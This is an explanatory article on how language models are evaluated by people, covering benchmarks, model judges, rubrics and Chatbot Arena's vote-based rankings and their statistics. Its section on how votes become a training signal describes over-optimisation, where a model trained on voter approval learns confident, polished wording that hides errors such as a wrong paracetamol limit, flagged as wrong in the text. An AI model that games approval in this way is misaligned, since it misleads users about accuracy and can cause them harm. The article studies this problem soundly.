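# Human evaluation of language models: strengths, weaknesses and the risk of over-optimising to a narrow target

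## How language models are evaluated

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Evaluation means finding out how good a model's output is. Developers need it to decide which version to release, customers to choose between products, and researchers to tell whether a new method has improved anything. Human evaluation covers any measurement in which people judge a model's outputs, or in which researchers measure people while they use the model. An automated metric is a score that a computer calculates without a person judging the individual output. Tests often combine the two, as when teachers write the questions and a program marks the answers.

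### Why open-ended text is hard to score

When a question has a known answer, a program can grade a model's reply without anyone reading it. For example, it can check the reply to "What is 17 times 24?" against 408. Much of what people ask for can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto describes a move from a few correct answers to "thousands of correct answers". No annotator can write them all down, and they can only be judged as better or worse, not right or wrong.

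Requests with many good answers are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to sort them, finding 26,070 that allow many good answers and 8,817 that do not. The split is rough because a model did the sorting and the collection leaves out long conversations. One query asks for a metaphor about time. "Time is a river" and "time is a weaver" are both good answers, but a grader using an answer key that listed only the first would mark the second wrong.

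Medical advice is hard to evaluate for a different reason, because the same fixed facts can be worded in any number of ways. Suppose an adult with a headache asks a model how many 500mg paracetamol tablets to take, and how often. *Paracetamol for adults*, a guidance page from Britain's National Health Service, gives the dose as one or two tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The model produces two answers.

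The polished answer reads: "Paracetamol is a safe and effective choice for a headache. Take one or two tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than twelve tablets in 24 hours. You should feel relief within the hour."

The plain answer reads: "1 or 2 tablets. Wait at least 4 hours before the next dose. 8 a day at most."

One figure in the polished answer is wrong. It gives the paracetamol limit as twelve tablets instead of eight. A reader who followed it could take 50% more than the limit, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

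### Four families of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The simplest kind has an answer key; for computer code, the scorer can run the model's program and see whether it passes a set of tests. As is typical, a program scores GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, by checking only whether the final answer matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 13.0% used human ratings and only 1.8% used human ratings alone. To include the paracetamol question in a benchmark with an answer key, somebody must reduce it to a question with one answer, such as the largest number of tablets an adult may take in 24 hours. The polished answer then fails and the plain answer passes, as they should. But the plain answer would also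 pass if it told the reader to wait only one hour between doses, because the key covers only the number of tablets.

Text-overlap metrics compare the model's words with a human-written reference answer. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. Hashimoto shows how these metrics go wrong with the example of a student who is asked whether the lectures are enjoyable and answers "Heck yes!" Against that reference, "Heck no!" scores 0.67 and "Yup" scores 0. The same problem arises with the paracetamol answers if the reference is "Take one or two tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours". The polished answer contains 21 of the reference's 22 words, all but "eight". The plain answer, which uses digits and different phrasing, contains 5. A metric that counts shared words therefore scores the polished but dangerous answer far higher.

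A model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade or compare the outputs of models. It can grade answers in any wording and needs no reference answer. Hashimoto describes its correlation with human ratings as surprisingly high, but warns that the length of an answer can sway it. Researchers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared such decisions with 6,200 grades from physicians and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.707. This score averages how well the judge's "met" and "not met" verdicts match the physicians', with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

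Whether a rubric catches the wrong figure in the polished answer depends on its criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar case on a large scale. It took medical answers from a model, made a copy of each that differed only by one planted error, and had a model grade both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, counting a tie as half a win, the unaltered answer won 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. A criterion such as "states a limit of eight tablets in 24 hours" would separate the two paracetamol answers, while "explains how often to take the medicine" gives both full marks. Without a rubric, catching the error depends on what the judge itself has learned about the drug. A current model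 has very probably learned the figure for paracetamol, but that is much less safe to assume for a rare medicine.

In human evaluation, people judge a model's output. Hashimoto ranks it as the most important form of evaluation for generated text and the standard against which researchers check each new automated metric. In the same lecture, Hashimoto says that it is slow and expensive, and that its results are often inconsistent. People's scores for the two paracetamol answers would depend on who they are and what the researcher asks them to do.

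### Four forms of human evaluation

In the most familiar form, a person rates one answer on a scale. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health platform and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the model's answers. Members of the public then rated answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as validity and trustworthiness, without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies and said they would be inclined to follow them. The model was of an older generation, but the finding concerns the raters, who could not see the errors from the text. A lay reader might well give the polished paracetamol answer a 5 on such a scale, while a pharmacist might give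 it a 1.

Many researchers prefer to show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each response is called a preference judgement, or vote, and can be a tie. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2023) explain in *Post Turing* that a detailed definition of a good answer is very hard to write, and that asking for an overall preference avoids the need for one. However, nobody knows which standard a given voter applied, and without a common standard people may choose the stylish answer over the correct one. The number of possible pairs of models also grows fast, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Arena, a public voting platform that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects votes on some of the possible pairs and uses them to rank the models with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

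Voters also disagree with one another, often with good reason. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of answers to open-ended queries, and the votes split widely on many pairs. The paracetamol pair would divide people for a worse reason, which is that some voters don't know the limit. Those who know it would pick the plain answer, while the others would have little but style to go by, and all their votes would be recorded with equal weight.

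Annotators can also mark each error in an answer, noting its type and seriousness. Farrow and colleagues listed 13 types of medical error, among them wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, judged whether the changes in 117 of the altered answers could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers for each answer. All 18 verdicts on wrong doses were that they could. The verdicts on invented evidence split evenly, and the two reviewers agreed on only two answers out of nine. These are small numbers, and the researchers had highlighted the altered passages, so the reviewers didn't have to find the errors, which is the laborious part. An annotator who checked every figure would find one serious error in the polished paracetamol answer and none in the plain one, and would record exactly where the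 error was.

Researchers can also measure what people achieve with a model, whereas all the forms above collect opinions about text. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Some participants had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. In the transcripts, users left out symptoms and sometimes passed over a correct suggestion. Exam questions put to the models alone could not have revealed this gap. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may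 be better at drawing the facts out of users.

A clinical trial goes further and measures what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and for 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. Such trials are rarer than votes and ratings because they take a lot of work and can still give an uncertain answer. A much simpler test would be enough for the two paracetamol answers. People could read one of them and then say how many tablets they would take in a day.

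### Reliability, validity and proxies

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result. Validity is how well a score measures the quality its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 67 is reliable but not valid. A scale that varies between 64 and 70 is unreliable, even if its average is right.

A measurement can be valid for one purpose and not for another. If 800 of 1,000 lay readers vote for the polished paracetamol answer, and a second thousand split the same way, the vote is highly reliable. It is a valid measure of which answer such readers like, but it doesn't show which answer is safe to follow, and adding ten thousand more voters of the same kind would not change that.

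A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. A visitor to an unfamiliar town may choose the restaurant with the longest queue because they cannot judge the food from the street. The queue is a reasonable guide unless the owner pays people to stand in it. Language-model evaluation needs proxies too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which can be measured directly, with an ability such as mathematical reasoning, which researchers have to infer from scores on particular tests. One check is whether different mathematics tests agree with one another, and agree more closely than they do with tests of other abilities.

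Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with some evidence that they measure what their makers intended, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How votes become a training signal

Developers also use human judgements to train models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three main steps.

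1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the developer stores their votes.
2. The developer trains a reward model on the votes. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. It can then score answers that no person has ever read.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

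Developers use a reward model because training requires scoring far more answers than people could vote on. Its scores are a proxy for people's votes, which are themselves a proxy for what the developer means by a good answer.

Where an exact check exists, as with the final answer to a maths problem or the tests for a piece of code, developers can train a model without votes by rewarding it for passing the check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) says that practitioners use learned rewards where no such check exists, including for proofs and open-ended answers, and calls these rewards fragile. Developers have also begun to use rubric scores as rewards, as Farrow and colleagues point out, so an error that a rubric misses goes unpenalised in training as well as in testing.

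The paracetamol answers show the problem with using the same kind of vote to both train and evaluate a model. Suppose most voters choose the polished answer, and make similar choices on thousands of other pairs. The reward model learns to score warm, confident prose highly, because the winning answers have that in common, and nothing in the votes indicates that twelve should have been eight. RLHF then trains the language model to write more in that style. When the developer shows the new version to similar voters, they prefer it to the old one and the score rises. The rise shows that voters approve of the new version more, but it is poor evidence that the advice has become more accurate, because the developer has trained the model to win this kind of vote. With enough training, the approval score can keep rising after the quality of the answers has stopped improving or begun to fall, which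 is over-optimisation. To detect this, the developer needs a measurement that was not used in training, such as a pharmacist's check of the figures.

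## How votes become a ranking

### From a prompt to a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes several of the platform's founders, describes how Arena collects votes. Users type whatever prompt they like, and the site sends it to two models and shows the answers side by side without the models' names. The user votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation with both models first if the choice isn't clear. After the vote, the site reveals which models wrote the answers. To keep the comparison blind, a filter discards conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

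This design avoids some weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Arena collects new prompts every day. Nobody has to write an answer key, so the site can compare poems as easily as answers to a sum. The prompts also come from people using the models for their own purposes. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages, although 77% of the conversations were in English. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its general text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes.

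### One score per model

The simplest ranking would order models by the share of votes they win, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then come out too high. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a single score. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

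If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A wins is 50%, and it rises as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Arena uses this formula to score models, and developers use it to train most reward models, which score individual answers.

Arena converts the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In those units the formula becomes

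P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 30 points then means an expected win rate of about 54.3%, and a lead of 2 points about 50.3%. The zero point is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena fixed it by assigning Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, a rating of 1,114.

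A program fits the scores to all the votes at once, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. For example, with three models and 100 votes on each pair, A might beat B 60 times, B might beat C 60 times and A might beat C 64 times. No set of scores reproduces these results exactly, because scores that gave A a 60% win rate over B, and B the same over C, would imply that A beats C about 69% of the time. The best fit places A 57 points above B and B 57 points above C, which predicts 58 wins for A over B, 58 for B over C and 66 for A over C. The individual predictions are slightly off, but each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total, which is 124 for A.

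Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. It also shows closely matched models together more often than random pairing would, because their relative strength is least certain. To correct for the uneven sampling, Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on the pairs shown most often.

Arena originally used Elo updating, which adjusts two models' ratings after every vote. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these ratings never settle on the true values, even if true values exist, whereas a fit to the whole set of votes does. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared four ranking methods and found that the same votes can produce different rankings depending on the method. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation. It also offers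 versions of the ranking that adjust for style or factual accuracy.

### Intervals and tied ranks

Another set of voters would have produced slightly different scores. Arena therefore prints a confidence interval with each score, a range that allows for the luck of which votes happened to come in. With the usual 95% interval, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the score that an unlimited number of similar votes would give. The first four places in one recent edition of Arena's text ranking looked like this:

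| Place | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516–1,536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517–1,527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505–1,517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501–1,513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The last column shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The leader's interval goes down to 1,516, and two other models have intervals that extend above that, so the leader could be third. The upper end of the fourth model's interval is 1,513, which is below both of the top two intervals, so it can't be better than third. Models used to share a rank when their intervals overlapped. Since November 2025, Arena has given every model its own rank and shown ties only in the spread. A reader who looks only at the first column now sees a strict order that the votes may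 not support.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether two scores differ. Intervals of ±10 and ±5 overlap until the scores are 15 points apart, but if the two errors are independent, a gap of a little over 11 points would count as significant. The 4-point gap between first and second is well below both thresholds.

The interval narrows slowly as votes accumulate. For a model that mostly meets opponents of similar strength, the half-width is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes, so halving the interval takes four times as many votes. This rule gives ±10 for 4,273 votes and ±5 for 20,779, as in the table. Narrow categories have the widest intervals because they receive fewer votes. In the French-language ranking of December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) put a Baidu model first on 179 votes, with an interval of ±47 and a rank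 spread from 1 to 38.

### How many votes a gap needs

For a direct comparison of two models, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula. Let δ be the better model's win rate minus one half. The number of decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties, is then

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The formula uses the conventional settings of a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. Chance moves the win rate in n votes by about 0.5/√n, and a real margin δ has to be about 3.24 times that size to be detected 90% of the time. Solving for n gives the formula. A 30-point gap, where δ is 0.043, requires about 1,400 votes, while a 2-point gap, where δ is 0.0029, requires over 300,000.

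Arena seldom has that many votes on one pair, so it relies on results against other opponents. If A beats C more often than B does, that is evidence that A is better than B, even if nobody has compared the two. The table's last column gives the number of votes each of the two models would need if it met many opponents of about its own strength.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Votes directly between the two | Votes for each model, many opponents |
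|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 | 270 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 79,000 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 317,000 | 635,000 |

For a single pair, indirect evidence is less efficient than direct votes, because both models' results against the rest carry their own error. Its advantage is that each vote helps to compare many pairs. A list of 427 models contains 90,951 pairs, and collecting 1,400 direct votes on each would take about 127 million votes. If each model instead had 2,800 votes against a mixture of opponents, about 600,000 votes would be enough, since each vote counts towards two models. The calculation assumes even matches and a Bradley–Terry formula that holds exactly, so it gives a lower limit.

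The leading models in Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026 were much closer than 30 points apart. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A 7-point lead corresponds to 51 wins in 100, and confirming it would take about 52,000 votes for each model. Few of the leading models have that many, and a newly added one has a few thousand. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other, so the first would beat the fifteenth in only about 55 of 100 votes. On software prompts, the top two models scored 1,549 and 1,548, and testing that one-point difference directly would take well over a million votes.

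Counting ties as half-wins pulls scores together. In Arena's ranking without ties, which keeps about three quarters of the votes, first and fourth place are 24 points apart, compared with 19 in the main table. A 30-point gap in the main table therefore implies a somewhat clearer majority among decisive votes, and about 800 of those might be enough to detect it, rather than 1,400. The top two models would still be far too close to separate.

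### Why a null result is weak evidence

Lee also examined the size of margins in real data, mainly an early set of Chatbot Arena votes in which 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of those pairs (17.6%), the better model's win rate was no higher than 60%, and a typical pair this close would need about 500 votes to detect the difference. The share of such near-ties was 14.2% in a set of image comparisons and 41% in a set of coding comparisons. The median margin in the Arena data was 0.32, a win rate of 82%, which can be detected with 26 votes. This contradicts the description in Lee's abstract of most comparisons as having small margins. Only close pairs need many votes, but a developer testing a small improvement to its own model will usually be comparing a close pair.

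A study that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a new version's true win rate is 56%. By Lee's formula, the study needs about 730 votes. With 50 votes, it would detect the improvement only about one time in seven. Even 200 votes give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true win rate is above 61%. Lee recommends that researchers publish the smallest margin their study could have detected, so that readers can distinguish an inconclusive result from evidence that the models are equal.

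Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin. This can reveal large differences, but a pilot of 50 votes has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A result of 56% could easily come from two equal models, or from one that wins 65% of the time, so it gives only a very rough estimate of the number of votes needed.

Choosing prompts carefully might reduce the number of votes required. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, on pairs of models that appeared in both. The variance in preferences from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on Arena at the median, so the same model tended to win more consistently on the prepared questions. Lee concludes that this makes differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed, because the median margin across all the pairs in each collection was slightly smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena.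 Prepared prompts also lack the variety that makes Arena's votes informative about everyday use. Lee proves that when the differences between two models are spread evenly over all types of prompt, no way of distributing votes among those types can make up for having too few votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues also tested how stable the rankings were by asking how few votes they would have to delete to change the order. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two neighbouring models, deleted the votes with the largest effect and refitted the scores to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

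Both deleted votes were upsets, in which the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved up to first. Upsets have so much influence because each vote in a Bradley–Terry fit pulls on a model's score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. A loss to an equal counts 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95 times in 100 counts 0.95. A careless vote, or one from a user with unusual taste, can therefore count nearly twice as much as a vote between equal models.

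This is a worst case, since deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly confirms that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically level. In the same check on 109,892 basketball results, removing 17 games could change the top team. Confidence intervals address part of the problem, but in some of the rankings that Huang and colleagues examined, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals lost that position when they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

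MT-Bench was much more stable, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully designed questions may be the reason. They also found that stability depends on the gap between scores. MT-Bench compared only six models, which probably helped too, because six models are less likely than several dozen to include two with nearly equal scores.

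### When one scale is not enough

A single scale assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Groups of voters can break this rule even when each person's own preferences are consistent. For example, a third of voters might rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit would give all three models the same score and predict an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. Such cycles could arise if one model were the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most entertaining.

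Cycles seem to matter little on Arena. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Formulas that allow for cycles were hardly any better than a single score per model at predicting votes that had not been used in the fitting.

The formula fails more clearly when two models are closely related. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, for example, are a large and a small model of the same generation from Meta. Based on their results against the same other opponents, the large one should beat the small one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Across all such pairs of sizes, votes were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the gap between the models were 26% wider. For pairs of versions of one model, the figure was 37%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested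 this pattern, though with wide margins of error. This is probably because related models write similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ and the better model wins more consistently. Personal taste in style and format plays a larger part when the models are unrelated.

Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to release a new version. Subtracting the old version's Arena score from the new one's usually understates how often voters prefer the better of the two. If the scores imply 55%, the typical figure for two versions is nearer 57%. By Lee's formula, that difference reduces the number of decisive votes needed from about 1,050 to 540. Direct votes between the two versions are the better test, although related models tie more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated pairs.

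### The cost in votes and days

Arena gives its voters free use of the models instead of paying them, so it has to wait for them to come. In early 2024 Chiang and colleagues were receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with more when a new model appeared. The November 2026 total averages about 7,000 votes a day since the launch. At that rate, if every vote compared the same two models, the site could settle a 30-point gap in a few hours, but a 2-point gap would take about 45 days. In practice, hundreds of comparisons share the same voters. A new model needs about 4,600 votes for an interval of ±10, about 18,500 for ±5 and about 116,000 for ±2. Its developer may well have replaced it before it collects enough votes for the ±2 interval.

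Rankings based on smaller groups of users take much longer to become precise. The French-language ranking grew from 45,352 votes in mid-October 2025 to 52,096 in late December, or about 100 a day. At that rate, narrowing a new model's interval to ±10 would have taken about a month and a half, even if every vote had included that model.

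## What a preference vote captures and what it misses

Even a precise ranking doesn't show why people prefer one model to another. To find out, researchers compare people's choices with other measurements of the same answers.

### What readers judge well

Someone who asks a model to write a message turning down a wedding invitation can tell at once whether the draft sounds like them and whether it would hurt the couple's feelings. No answer key could contain that information, because it depends on the people involved. The same is true of usefulness, tone and clarity, and the person who made the request is usually the best judge of them.

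People are also very good at noticing when an answer ignores the request. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) sometimes paired a model's answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. They gave human-written reference answers an average of 3.62 out of 5, near the middle of the four models' averages, which ranged from 3.49 to 3.79. A metric that measures overlap with these reference answers would have rewarded models for resembling text that raters found only average.

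Tone is harder to score by rule, because the right tone depends on the request. In 2025, Arena used a model to sort answers by tone and compared how often each kind won. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun, then vote for the answer that does it well. A politeness metric would have given those answers lower scores.

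Completeness matters to readers too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used software to score each answer in about 5,000 pairs of long explanatory answers on nine qualities, then calculated which qualities predicted the recorded preference. Coherence and completeness predicted it best, while factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people answer one another's questions, so the result describes readers' taste in explanations generally. Mistakes in the software's accuracy scores would make accuracy look less important than it is.

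### Errors that readers miss

Hosking and colleagues studied which errors lower a person's overall opinion of an answer. They collected 900 answers written by human writers and four models from 2023 in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of paid online workers marked each answer for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or getting a fact wrong. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then calculated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's own material lowered it much less.

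The second group either cared less about factual errors or didn't notice them. People also seem to struggle to judge facts separately from everything else. Workers marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though only the question had changed and the facts were no less likely to be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers first formed a bad impression, which then influenced how they judged each type of error.

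A second experiment tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way. Online workers marked the errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Hosking and colleagues report these shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Wording | Marked by online workers | Marked by the researchers |
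|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, but the workers marked the fewest there, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. In cautious answers, the workers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

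The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each wording and knew the purpose of the experiment. Chance could explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but is unlikely to explain the workers' 2.2%. The workers were told to check each answer for seven types of error and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned 60p a pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. Nobody pays Arena voters to check answers, so they probably look up even less.

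This experiment tested readers, and there is little reason to think they have become better at spotting a confident mistake since 2023, even though models have become much more accurate. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation can't show whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident. If confidence did raise the scores, training on such votes would reward a model for sounding certain.

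### Length, layout and tone

Voters tend to prefer longer answers, up to a point. In the data of Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) estimated how much length and formatting affect Arena's votes and introduced a way to remove that effect from the ranking.

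Their method, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g × d))

As before, a and b are the models' scores. The new quantity d is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length. Length is counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If A's answer has 520 tokens and B's has 500, d is about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20, the difference is still 20 tokens, but d is about 0.33. The program estimates g, which measures how strongly length affects votes, together with the models' scores.

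The program can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often than usual when their answer is longer, the program attributes the extra wins to length and sets g above zero. Suppose g is 0.8, a made-up figure, and two models are equally good except that one usually writes three times as much. Then d is 0.5, and the wordier model wins about 60% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put it about 70 points ahead. With style control, the length term accounts for the extra wins and the two models receive the same score.

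The full version also counts headings, bold passages and lists, but length has the largest effect. When Li and colleagues first applied it, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena's 2025 analysis added tone and the number of emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

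These corrections use observational voting data, so they can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for qualities that tend to accompany it. For example, a maths answer that shows its working is longer than a bare result and also more likely to be right. Style control may attribute part of that advantage to length and so remove some real quality from the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the two effects.

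Style control also doesn't account for whether an answer is true. If the plain paracetamol answer matched the polished one in length and layout, style control would make no adjustment between them, and voters who didn't know the limit would still have no reason to reject twelve tablets.

### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with a direct check for factual errors. It is an option for the text ranking and for the search ranking, which compares models that can look things up online, but the ordinary ranking remains the default. Arena produces the factual part in four steps.

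1. It takes a random sample of the comparisons that users have voted on.
2. It breaks both answers into single claims and keeps the ones that the web can settle. The age of a president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
3. Search agents, which are language models that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already verified.
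4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a bigger gap counts as a clearer win.

The polished paracetamol answer makes about five claims, one of them false. If the agents gave each true claim a probability of 0.95 and the false one 0.05, the polished answer would average 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the plain answer, so the plain answer would win whatever the voters thought. But averaging gives every claim equal weight. If the wrong limit appeared among nineteen correct claims in a longer answer, the average would be 0.905 and the gap would shrink from 0.18 to 0.045, although the advice would be just as dangerous.

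Arena then fits one score per model to the votes and the factual results together. The program looks for the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factual results

plus a small technical penalty. The weight w is the importance of facts. A weight of 0 gives a ranking by votes alone, and a weight of 1 gives a ranking by facts alone. Arena has set it at 25%, and users can't change it.

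A model never loses a factual comparison by making no checkable claims. If only one answer makes such claims, Arena records a tie when they are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. Arena relies on voters to keep evasive models from rising in the rankings, which is reasonable given how heavily raters penalised refusals in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

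Arena has checked over 2 million claims, more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 text comparisons and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 search comparisons. Text answers contained five claims on average, and the agents judged 87% of them true. Search answers contained nearly ten, of which they judged 89% true. At these rates, there are about two false claims for every three text answers. Many of these are probably slips that few readers would mind, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic". Accuracy was lowest on legal and government topics.

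The correlation between models' preference and factuality scores was positive but weak, though Arena gives no figure for it. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. The pattern differed between developers:

| Developer | Score as facts gain weight | Factual accuracy of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rises or stays level | Steady improvement |
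| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Rises or stays level | Sharp fall with Grok 4.1, then improvement |
| Anthropic | Falls or stays level | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google | Falls or stays level | Roughly level, with Gemini 2.5 still the most accurate |
| Meta | Falls heavily for Muse Spark 1.1 | Large improvement, but still behind |

Baidu's Ernie 5.1 also fell heavily, and most open-source models fell to a lesser degree. Nearly every developer's preference scores rose over time, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained Anthropic's most accurate Opus model until version 4.8. These results predate the Gemini 4 models that led Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

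The weak correlation between models' factual accuracy and their votes is what one would expect if voters overlook confident errors, as Hosking and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that voters ignore the truth. If most models get most claims right, accuracy varies too little to explain much of the ranking, and mistakes by the search agents would weaken the correlation further. Models that avoid making claims can also score well on facts and badly on votes.

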